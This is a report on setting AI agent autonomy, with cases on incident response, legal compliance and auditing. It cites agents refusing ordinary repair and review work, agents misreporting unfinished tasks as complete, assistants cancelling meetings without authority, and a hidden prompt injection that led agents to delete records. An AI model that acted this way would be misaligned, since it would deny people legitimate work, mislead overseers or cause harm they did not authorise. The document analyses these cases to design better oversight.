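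An attack differs from an outage because an opponent is also making choices. Disconnecting a machine from the network is easy to reverse, but nobody can take back data that an intruder has copied, so disconnection is a good candidate for automatic action, depending on which machine it is and how fast the attacker moves.

Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to confirm a suspected break-in. If the suspicion is right, the intruder reaches other machines during that time with probability *r* and does $200,000 of damage. Isolating the machine for those 15 minutes costs *W* whether or not the suspicion is right. If *p* is the probability of a real break-in, isolating at once is cheaper when

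*p* > *W* / (*r* × 200,000).

Let *W* be $100 for an employee's laptop and $15,000 for a server that handles payments. These figures are invented, as are the two values of *r*:

| Machine | Fast attacker (*r* = 0.3) | Slow attacker (*r* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Isolate if *p* is above 0.2% | Isolate if *p* is above 5% |
| Payment server | Isolate if *p* is above 25% | Wait for the analyst |

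Against a fast attacker, a script should isolate a laptop on almost any serious suspicion, because stopping to ask would be the worse mistake even if most of the alarms were false. Isolating the payment server requires much stronger evidence, and against a slow attacker it is better to ask first, however strong the evidence is.

The calculation treats false alarms as accidents, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. If a few suspicious signals are enough to disconnect the payment server, an attacker can easily shut down the business by sending them. An organisation can limit this risk by capping how many machines a script may isolate in an hour and by not allowing it to isolate the most important ones.

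An attacker can also put instructions to the agent in logs, emails and support messages. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, a customer support note contained a hidden request to delete data. Restricted permissions still allowed such deletions. On four of the databases, these requests caused between a third and just over half of the loss of original records that remained under those permissions. An agent investigating a break-in reads more hostile text than almost any other agent, which is a strong reason to let it read and report but not delete.

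Error rates from ordinary outages don't apply to attacks. A 5% rate of harmful acts is a useful estimate when faults arise by chance, but an attacker who discovers what fools the agent can fool it every time.

Fixed responses have the same weakness. If a script blocks an attacker's address, the attacker can switch to another, and somebody then has to work out what the new traffic has in common with the old. So investigating an attack takes at least as much adaptivity as investigating an outage. Mohsin and colleagues advise giving an AI high autonomy to block known threats and low autonomy to investigate new ones. This makes sense for authority, but applied to adaptivity it would leave the investigation to people and scripts just when the attacker's next move is hardest to predict.

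Responders may also not know at first whether they are dealing with an attack or a fault, as at Cloudflare. Their early measures should therefore do little harm in either case. Isolating one suspicious machine is usually safe enough, but blocking a whole country's visitors does too much harm. So does wiping a machine, because it destroys the evidence of how an intruder got in or what broke.

Finally, an agent may refuse to help. In Incident-Arena, the safeguards AI companies build in against hacking sometimes blocked ordinary repair work. When Fu and colleagues later asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review the records of all 3,000 runs for signs of cheating, it refused to review 696 of them. Material from a real attack looks much more like hacking than those records did, so measures that must work within minutes, such as isolating a machine, should run from a script that doesn't depend on a model.

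## Worked case: checking legal compliance

Unlike ending an outage, checking a contract against the law rarely has to finish within minutes, and an AI can do it without changing anything. But mistakes can stay hidden for months, and whoever relied on the check remains responsible for them.

### Fixed checks and open questions

STRIDE gives compliance checking a single dynamism score of 0.80, although the work ranges from very stable to very dynamic. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) automates a stable kind, comparing non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with a company's own guidelines. In one example, the checker checks whether an agreement covers spoken information, whether somebody must confirm that information in writing, and whether the deadline for doing so is ten days or less. An agreement that allows 30 days fails. These checks are the same for every agreement, so a script can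 run them.

Other checks depend on what the reviewer finds along the way. A later letter may have changed a contract's payment terms, and that letter may rely on a definition in a third document, so the reviewer can't list all the documents to read before starting. The checks also depend on jurisdiction. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) points out that a clause capping liability may need exceptions because of statute or public policy. The law governing the contract determines which exceptions it needs. If one country's law requires a company to keep certain records and another's requires it to delete them, somebody has to decide which duty prevails.

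The law can also change. The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on many "high-risk" AI systems from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal and postponed the duties to December 2027 or later, so a checklist written in June would have been wrong by August.

Even when the law changes, a check can still be a lookup, like checking an exchange rate, if somebody updates the checklist with each change. The check becomes dynamic when the reviewer has to work out which version of the law applied on a given date. Secondary sources may not settle this. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the Parliament and Council adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, but the regulation itself is dated 8 July.

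### Late discovery and personal responsibility

Suppose a company uses one template for 40 contracts a month, and a faulty clause in it costs $200 per contract to renegotiate. If an auditor finds the fault after ten months, the company must spend $80,000 to repair 400 contracts. Holding the template back for a week while a lawyer read it would have delayed about ten contracts. Asking a person therefore usually does less harm than missing a fault, which widens the review band. Exceptions include court deadlines and the 72 hours that EU data protection law normally allows for reporting a data breach to the regulator.

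An organisation also gets little feedback when mistakes are discovered late. An engineer learns within minutes whether a repair worked, but a lawyer may not learn that a clause was unenforceable unless somebody disputes it.

The person who signs a document is responsible for its errors, even if an AI tool introduced them. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving material invented or misused by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, somebody had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Courts have fined lawyers and people representing themselves, and have referred lawyers for professional discipline. Using a specialist product is no excuse. In October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tracker includes only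 matters where somebody noticed the problem, so it doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain errors.

### Missed problems and false alarms

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that legal AI tools change faster than new tests of them appear, and that the tests measure different tasks. Few tests report missed problems and false alarms separately, but three from 2026 either do so or give enough figures to calculate both.

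Malik and colleagues compared five real NDAs with 95 guidelines from one company, whose legal team verified the right answers. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave AI systems 1,300 legal excerpts. These contained 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 were wrong, mostly because the team had altered them. Demir used 5,314 passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. For each passage, the model had to pick from a list what the earlier case had decided or answer "none of these", which was the right answer for 1,670 passages.

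| Test | System | Problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDAs (Malik and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, single prompt | 32% of breaches | 69% of flags |
| NDAs (Malik and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 with PolicyGuard | 19% of breaches | 32% of flags |
| Citations (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-5 agent | 16% of wrong citations | About 59% of flags |
| Court holdings (Demir) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% of cases with no right option | Under 8% of cases with one |
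| Court holdings (Demir) | Jev | 30% of cases with no right option | 26% of cases with one |

(The NDA figures are averages over the five contracts. The 59% follows from the recall of 84.4% and the combined score, F1, of 55.0% that Liu and colleagues report.)

In the NDA test, overall accuracy again hides these errors. The single prompt was right 75.8% of the time, but a program that declared everything compliant would have scored 86.5% without finding a single breach. (Malik and colleagues also put the compliant share at roughly 70%, which doesn't fit that figure.)

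PolicyGuard reduced both kinds of mistake without giving the model more autonomy. It turns each guideline in advance into a logical rule and a few true-or-false questions. The model answers the questions from the text of the contract, and ordinary software applies the rule. This also made the results more consistent. PolicyGuard got 92.1% of the decisions right in all ten identical runs, compared with 69.1% for the single prompt.

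Malik and colleagues also compared PolicyGuard with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, on 40 guidelines and four of the contracts. Cowork, which worked from the raw guidelines, was right 75.6% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85.0% with Claude Opus 4.6. PolicyGuard scored 87.1% with the older Sonnet 4.5. Its lead over Cowork with Opus is only three or four decisions out of 160, and the team was testing its own product. Still, the agent showed no advantage on this stable task that would justify its extra freedom.

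Agents did better at checking citations, where one search often determines the next. An agent built on GPT-5 that could search legal databases and revise its assessment after each result had 26.2% higher recall (the share of wrong citations it found) than GPT-5 without those tools. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because it couldn't always get the page numbers. A few of its apparent false alarms may have been correct, because it also found real errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before language models were in common use.

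Newer models still need such checks. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, which is no longer current.

Jev is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In Demir's results, it chose a wrong authority about 129 fewer times than Gemini when none of the options was right, but it declined at least 660 more times when one was. Counting only these two mistakes, Jev is the better choice only if a wrong citation does at least five times as much harm as an unnecessary lookup. A wrong citation in a court filing probably does far more harm than that, but one in rough notes may not. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed,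 and sending the rest to a person, halved Gemini's wrong citations.

Other results are harder to convert into costs. *CompliBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot rule violations in conversations, found that they flagged too many compliant turns and still missed real violations, often because they misjudged when a guideline applied. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's assessments of compliance with the AI Act had a rank correlation of 0.856 with those of legal experts. Rank correlation measures how closely two reviewers agree on the order of cases, so a model that rated every case one step too leniently would have the same correlation but could miss many breaches.

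### When the rule has changed

A fixed check is most dangerous when its rule is out of date, because it keeps returning clear answers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether models would detect an outdated rule. It used internet technical standards instead of statutes, because their publisher records exactly which document replaced which. Each model received an answer that cited a standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. It then had to judge whether the standard was still in force on a given date.

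With a complete record of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but so would a simple lookup. Shah and colleagues then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 of the replaced documents as in force:

| Model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
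| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models had the same evidence in both cases but trusted the record over it. When warned that the record was incomplete, all the models except Gemma caught most of what the record had led them to miss. The warning also brought back false alarms, in which a model treated a document as replaced when a newer one had only updated it. Every such document had a title almost identical to the newer one's, so the models may have been judging partly by how similar the titles were.

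The models only reviewed fixed material in a single pass, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would perform. An agent could look for a missing amendment, but it might stop as soon as it read "in force" in the record. An organisation could reduce this risk by having the model assess the documents before it sees the record, then sending any disagreement between its assessment and the record to a person.

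Models' verdicts may also depend little on the rule itself. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, each with the rule that governed it. The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time. Deleting the rule changed only 5% to 8% of verdicts, and reversing its obligations, by turning "must" into "must not", changed 6% to 14%.

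Much of this is probably because the cases were easy. A description of a company selling patients' records without consent suggests the answer even without the rule. When a model did need the rule to answer correctly, it followed the rule closely. The models are also small or old. But a test of easy cases can't show whether a checker will notice a new rule. To test that, an organisation would need cases whose right answer changes when the law does.

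### When the law treats the two errors unequally

The law sometimes punishes one mistake much more heavily than the other. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff in banks and other regulated businesses must report suspected money laundering as soon as practicable. Those who fail to report can face up to five years in prison, while the Act protects those who report properly from claims that they breached confidentiality. Similarly, in the US, a wilful failure to report can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison, while the law protects banks from civil claims over the reports they file.

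Suppose a needless report costs a bank $500 and a missed one costs it $50,000. By the threshold rule, the bank should report when the probability of laundering exceeds 500/50,500, or about 1%. This calculation omits the time investigators spend reading the report and the delay to an innocent customer's payment, so the bank may report more often than is good for everyone else. A UK bank also can't raise its threshold just because reports are expensive, since the duty to report applies once somebody knows or suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, laundering.

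Like network attackers, criminals adapt, splitting payments and moving money through new accounts when they learn what triggers an alert, so an agent may catch more of them than a fixed list of warning signs would. But an agent with authority to contact customers could put the bank's staff in serious trouble if it emailed a customer to clear up a suspicion. In the UK, a member of staff who reveals that a report has been made, in a way likely to harm an investigation, can go to prison for up to two years.

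Auditors also treat a missed breach as the worse mistake. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, written with the accounting firm PwC Germany, concludes that a checker should avoid marking a non-compliant passage as compliant "at all costs".

Taken literally, that would mean flagging every passage. The 2025 paper also mixes up "false positive" and "false negative" when it explains this. The mistake is easy to make because the meaning of each term depends on whether "positive" stands for a breach or for compliance, so "missed breach" and "false alarm" are less likely to be confused.

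### An illustration with 10,000 clauses

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 clauses to check, of which 200 breach a rule. A fixed checklist misses 40 breaches and wrongly flags 98 clauses. An agent that can follow references and look up amendments misses 16 breaches and wrongly flags 392 clauses. Each missed breach costs $5,000, and reviewing each flag costs $50 of a person's time.

The checklist raises 160 correct flags and 98 false ones, so it costs

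40 × $5,000 + 258 × $50 = $212,900.

The agent raises 184 correct flags and 392 false ones, so it costs

16 × $5,000 + 576 × $50 = $108,800.

Now suppose the agent rewrites the clauses it flags and nobody reviews the changes. Every false alarm becomes a wrong correction, at $1,000 each, and the total is

16 × $5,000 + 392 × $1,000 = $472,000.

| | Checklist | Agent, with review | Agent, correcting unreviewed |
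|---|---|---|---|
| Missed breaches | $200,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Reviewing flags | $12,900 | $28,800 | $0 |
| Wrong corrections | $0 | $0 | $392,000 |
| Total | $212,900 | $108,800 | $472,000 |

Choosing the less adaptive checklist over the reviewed agent costs an extra $104,100 in this example. Giving the agent more authority, by letting it make its own corrections, costs an extra $363,200. Underestimating how much the task will change is therefore an expensive mistake, but giving the agent too much authority is about three and a half times as expensive.

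The reviewed agent keeps its advantage across a fairly wide range of costs for a missed breach. It finds 24 more breaches than the checklist and raises 318 more flags in total.

Reviewing those extra flags costs $15,900, so the agent is cheaper overall if a missed breach costs more than about $660. The agent could also cost up to $10 more per clause to run.

The result is more sensitive to the reviewers' accuracy. The sums assume that reviewers judge every flag correctly, but people who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. About two thirds of the agent's flags are false, compared with 38% of the checklist's. If the agent's reviewers wrongly dismissed 21 of its 184 correct flags while the checklist's reviewers dismissed no correct flags, the agent would lose its whole advantage. The sums also assume that the agent misses only 8% of breaches, a smaller share than any system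 missed in the three tests above.

Letting the agent correct clauses without review would be better than review only if a wrong correction cost less than about $73. That seems unlikely for contracts, since a rewritten clause can look polished and still be unenforceable. The $73 threshold depends on the agent repairing all 184 real breaches correctly.

Safin and Balta describe a middle course called write staging, in which the agent's changes remain drafts until someone accepts them. If reading a proposed correction added $20 to each review, the total would be $120,320. The company would get most of the benefit of automatic drafting, and no wrong correction would take effect unless a reviewer accepted it.

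### Limits that apply whatever the sum says

With different costs, the calculation could favour an agent that acts alone. Suppose a bank saves $30 of staff time whenever an AI refuses a loan by itself, and the AI's mistakes cost the bank an average of $10 per decision. Automatic refusal then saves the bank an average of $20 each time, but the law may still forbid it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and demand human intervention.

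A person's nominal approval may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose staff nearly always follow the score could therefore be in breach even though a person formally makes the final decision.

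The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many tools for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, but usually not ordinary contract checkers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight must also match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so greater autonomy requires stronger oversight.

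Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It does for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, it limits autonomy less directly, because an overseer can't override a decision that an agent has already sent out and nobody can recall.

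According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep each system's logs for at least six months. Compliance errors can take longer than that to surface, so an organisation that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to find out what went wrong.

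Neither article applies yet. Under the 2026 amendment, both take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys, they take effect on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

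A recommender should treat such duties as limits on the options, not as another cost. It should rule out every arrangement the law forbids and then choose the cheapest of the rest. If the bank instead added an expected fine of $10 to each automatic refusal, breaking the law would still come out $10 cheaper. Safin and Balta similarly treat compliance requirements as hard limits on what an agent can reach and which decisions it can make alone.

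These limits mostly concern authority. Article 22 doesn't stop an agent from choosing which documents to read before a person decides on a loan, although data protection law may restrict which personal data it can use. Where the law leaves room, an organisation can relax a check as evidence builds up. Safin and Balta describe a public body that used AI to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. Once the system was accurate enough, the body stopped requiring a person to approve every item and sent only the uncertain ones to an expert. A document sent to the wrong department still reached a person who could forward it, which isn't true of a refusal sent straight to an applicant.

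## Finding and correcting wrong recommendations after deployment

Many wrong recommendations about autonomy go unnoticed unless an organisation looks for them. By contrast, when a document goes to the wrong department, the department returns it and somebody learns of the mistake.

### The traces each mistake leaves

Too much autonomy usually leaves a record. An unneeded agent raises the computing bill, logs of blocked actions show where an agent tried to exceed its permissions, and people complain after accidents.

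Too little autonomy is harder to notice than too much. Staff may work around a weak tool by pasting the task into another one, or the same kind of task may keep coming back to a person for help. If a script reports that all is well during an outage, the only record shows a successful run.

This difference can mislead anyone who corrects a recommender by counting complaints. Suppose the recommender makes 20 mistakes of each kind in a month, and the organisation notices 16 of the cases where it recommended too much autonomy but only 5 where it recommended too little. Recommending too much then looks about three times as common as recommending too little. If the organisation responds by recommending fewer agents, it will more often recommend too little autonomy, and most of those mistakes will go unnoticed.

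Some signs of a wrong recommendation could point to either mistake. A blocked action may mean that an agent overreached, or that its permissions are too narrow for the job. Repeated requests for help may mean that a tool has too little freedom, or that no AI can do the task. Somebody has to read a few cases before changing the rule.

How often experts overrule an AI can be a misleading measure of how often it is wrong. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) points out that experts look harder at high-stakes cases, so they may overrule the AI more often there even if its work is no worse. Seeing a low score may also make them more likely to overrule the AI. The paper recommends comparing cases within the same level of risk and relying mainly on later outcomes.

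### Outcomes nobody sees

Even a complete record shows only what happened at the level of autonomy the organisation chose. If a script handled a task, nobody knows what an agent would have found. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them.

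*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. If a loan officer approved a loan that an AI would refuse, the repayment record shows who was right, but there is no such record if the officer refused a loan that the AI would approve. The data can therefore test a stricter rule much better than a more generous one.

Past records don't show how a task would have turned out with more or less autonomy than was used. Suppose a new rule would move 1,500 of 10,000 past tasks from a script to an agent. The agent might have failed on all of them or none, so the failure rate under the new rule is uncertain by up to 15 percentage points. More records of scripts doing these tasks wouldn't narrow that range.

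The problem gets worse if a recommender learns from its own records. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a system that carries out only the actions it scores highly. If it scores an action too low, it never tries the action and so never corrects the score. Adding randomness among the high-scoring actions doesn't help, because the system still never tries the others. To correct these errors, it must give every action some minimum chance of being tried.

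*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system can learn well from partial results if it keeps trying alternatives. The paper's program chooses which language model should answer a question. In training, it chose partly at random and received only the chosen model's score and cost. Across eight sets of questions, it averaged 70.8 out of 100 at half the cost of the best rival program, which averaged 60.6 despite having trained on every model's results. But after training it always picks the model it rates highest, so it would stop learning about the others. Random choices were also harmless in this test, but trying agents at random on a live database could do harm.

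### Four checks, from cheapest to dearest

The easiest check is to keep a good log. It should record the task description the recommender received, the score, the reason for the score, the threshold and the autonomy level chosen. Without these, nobody can tell whether a bad recommendation came from a wrong score or a badly set threshold.

The log should also record an outcome judged by someone other than the system that did the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks, according to an outside check.

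The organisation can run another level of autonomy in parallel without letting it affect anything. When a script handles an outage, an agent with read-only access can investigate the same outage, and staff can compare the findings afterwards. When an agent handles a task, a script can run beside it. If the script keeps reaching the same correct result, the agent probably isn't needed. Staff shouldn't see the second result until they have finished, or it will influence their work.

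Parallel runs work better for diagnosis and document checks than for repairs, because the agent can't change the system and so can't react to the effects of its repairs. *READY or Not* makes a similar distinction. A team can test a new rule on saved runs if the rule decides only which finished work goes to a reviewer. If the rule changes what happens during the work, the team has to run or simulate the work with the rule in place.

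If both levels of autonomy are safe, the organisation can assign them at random. D'Amour explains that a randomised comparison can measure the difference between two systems in use, while comparing a system in use with one that only makes suggestions usually gives a range for that difference.

The third check is to audit a random sample of the tasks that the recommender judged stable. If an error occurs in a share *r* of cases, the chance of finding at least one in *n* audits is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least

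ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*).

| Share of cases with an error | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A test on 30 tasks, the size of STRIDE's, would have only a 45% chance of including an error that occurs in 2% of cases. These figures hold only if auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 39%, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did with silent defects, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of finding a 2% error rises from 149 to about 380.

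Finding one error is much easier than measuring how common errors are. Estimating a 2% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 audits. The audited cases must also be independent, so an organisation learns less from 149 tasks from three customers than from 149 tasks from 149 customers.

A random sample also contains few of the cases needed to test whether a recommender can spot changing tasks. In Jarmak's example, 2% of the items in a workload are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample of 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items is more informative, provided the team reweights the results to match the real workload.

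Finally, the organisation can compare outcomes by score. In this invented example, the threshold for using an agent is 0.2:

| Estimated probability that the task needs an agent | Average estimate | Share that needed an agent, from 100 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.15 | 31% |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.30 | 34% |

The recommender's estimates are accurate for the lowest group but much too low for the middle group, whose tasks should mostly go to an agent. Raising every estimate by the same amount would be the wrong correction because it would make the lowest group's estimates too high. With 100 audits, the true share in the middle group is probably between 22% and 40%. With only 50 audits, the range would be 18% to 44%, and the case for a change would be less clear.

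### Changing the level during a task

These checks improve later recommendations. A system can also correct the current one if it detects partway through that the task isn't going as expected. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for when a weaker model should hand its work to a stronger one.

Let *b* be the weaker model's estimated chance of success, *q* the stronger model's chance, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, *g* the cost of handing over and *k* the cost of the computing the weaker model still has to do. Handing over costs *g* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and finishing alone costs *k* + (1 − *b*)*L*. The model should therefore hand over when

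*b* < *q* − *g*/*L* + *k*/*L*.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can call an engineer. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, the engineer is right 95% of the time, calling costs $100, and the agent's remaining work costs $20, the agent should call when its chance of success falls below 87% (0.95 − 0.10 + 0.02).

This rule hands over too readily at the start because it compares handing over now with never handing over, which leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the weaker model began with a 60% chance of success and the rule set a threshold of 83%, so the rule handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. By the end it had handed over 68% of tasks and reached 93.4% accuracy. A schedule that allowed for waiting kept the threshold below 10% until the last step, then raised it to 75%. It handed over 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy.

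Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 short programming tasks, using two small models that are now old. The weaker one solved 62.3% and the stronger one 80.9%. The system handed a task to the stronger model whenever the weaker model's estimated chance of success fell below a fixed 50%. It handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% of all tasks. It generated about as much text as the weaker model working alone, while a system that waited for each answer to be complete needed 41% more text for similar accuracy. The handover system would still cost more to run than the weaker model alone, because the stronger model's text costs more to produce.

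The chief danger is a model that is wrong but looks confident. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and handovers fell from 47% of tasks to 37%. A manager who saw only the handover rate might think the system had improved.

*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes *AgentRunner*, a system that changes how closely it checks an agent while the agent works. It runs on a software platform for businesses with many branches. In the light tier, an agent plans and acts through a gateway that enforces its permissions. The standard tier adds a second model that reviews the plan, and the full tier adds a third that checks the result and a fourth that proposes repairs. The tiers therefore concern the agent's authority more than its adaptivity.

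A risk score helps determine a task's starting tier. The score is based on the type of operation, the number of records affected, whether the task crosses branches or brands, and past failures. The system moves a task to a higher tier if the agent tries to change data in the light tier, the task spreads to more records, or a reviewer finds a new risk. The agent can't move its own task back down.

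Pan and Hou compared several versions on 537 tasks from the business:

| Version | Tasks completed | Risky actions without review | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no added checks | 62.4% | 12.8% | 18.5 s | $0.042 |
| Full checks on every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | 42.1 s | $0.098 |
| AgentRunner | 88.9% | 0.5% | 22.4 s | $0.041 |

Full checks on every task led to time-outs and needless interruptions, which Pan and Hou say explain this approach's lower success rate. Both are signs that an AI has too little authority, and an organisation can count them.

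About 8.2% of tasks moved up a tier during the work, and Pan and Hou estimate that 3.4% had started in the wrong one. They don't explain the difference, though some of the moves were false alarms. They removed the reviewer, the final check and the repair step in turn, but not the ability to change tiers. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of correcting the tier during a task from the benefit of choosing it well at the start.

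The triggers mostly detect risky actions, not omitted ones. If a light-tier agent answers a question from an outdated record, it changes nothing and activates no trigger. When Pan and Hou removed the final check, 15.1% of the tasks that agents marked as complete were incomplete. Only the full tier always includes that check, and that tier handled just 14.9% of tasks.

### The assistants that cancelled meetings

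A much older project shows what can go wrong when a system has to decide how long to wait for a person. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the Electric Elves, software assistants that about ten people in a research group used in 2000. Each person's assistant, called Friday, could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

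The first version of Friday learned from examples when to decide by itself and when to ask the user. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which left colleagues sitting in meeting rooms. The team then changed Friday to decide alone if the user didn't reply within five minutes.

That change gave the agents too much autonomy instead of too little. Tambe's Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give, both times after generalising wrongly from its examples. Pynadath's Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out. A Friday agent also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

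The fixed limit was bound to work badly because response times varied so much. Users took an average of five minutes to reply at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of a reply stays the same from minute to minute, as the team assumed in its model, 63% of users at their desks would answer within five minutes but only 8% of those on a handheld would, and Friday would have to guess for the rest.

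The team replaced the learned rule with a planner that compared the quality of Friday's decision with the user's and accounted for the chance of a reply and the disruption caused by making others wait or moving the meeting. Friday could now ask the user, postpone the meeting once by 15 minutes to gain time, ask again and then decide. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding immediately scored 14.8 in the model, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking first but deciding if no answer came scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored no higher than deciding immediately.

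Over seven months the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and the new version never repeated the four mistakes. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. The evidence is limited because the users belonged to the group that built the system and there was no comparison group.

The planner wasn't always necessary. The costs and response times hardly varied when choosing who would give a talk, so the team replaced the planner for that task with three lines of code that asked the group's leader and then decided. On records of three past choices, the two versions would have closed the bidding at similar times.

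### When it is safe to start low

A reliable way to hand over makes it much cheaper to start with too little autonomy. Suppose, as before, that too little autonomy costs 40 and too much costs 10, so an agent is worthwhile above a probability of 0.2. Now let the script hand over to an agent when it notices that the task has changed. If it notices 90% of the time and a handover costs 4, starting too low costs

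0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6

on average, and the threshold rises to 10/17.6, or 0.57. Many tasks that needed an agent from the start under the old threshold can now begin with a script.

| Changes noticed | Cost of a handover | Average cost of starting too low | Threshold for starting with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 4 | 7.6 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 4 | 29.2 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 30 | 31 | 0.24 |

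(These figures leave out needless handovers, which would lower the threshold for starting with an agent.)

Most of the benefit disappears if the script fails to detect the change. The Cloudflare script would not have handed over at 11:35, because its connection test passed. A second test a few minutes later would have been more likely to catch the fault than a confidence estimate from the script.

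Most of the benefit also disappears if the handover comes too late. An agent that takes over after an intruder has copied the data can't undo the loss. Whoever takes over needs to know what has happened. Shaikh's design passes on the partial work, the tools used and the evidence found, and counts the time spent reading them as a drawback of handing over.

The handover must also stop the original system from acting. Jarmak warns that a system may record a reviewer's rejection without blocking the action. AgentRunner holds a risky action until someone approves it, even if the system restarts in the meantime. This protects data but can prolong an outage, so someone has to be available to approve or reject the action.

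Scerri and colleagues derive a rule under which a system should stop waiting for a person's answer and take the decision back when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. If each minute of waiting adds the same harm and the chance of a reply stays constant, the comparison never changes, so a system that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit makes sense when each minute does more harm than the last, or when a long silence suggests that nobody will answer.

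### When to recompute the thresholds

An organisation should recompute its thresholds whenever the costs or error rates behind them change. Suppose the cost of 10 for needless autonomy comes entirely from harmful actions, and a new model halves their frequency. The cost falls to 5, and the threshold falls from 0.2 to 5/(5 + 40), or about 0.11. A new backup that the agent can't delete could have a similar effect. If the only engineer who could take over from a stuck script leaves, the cost of too little autonomy rises.

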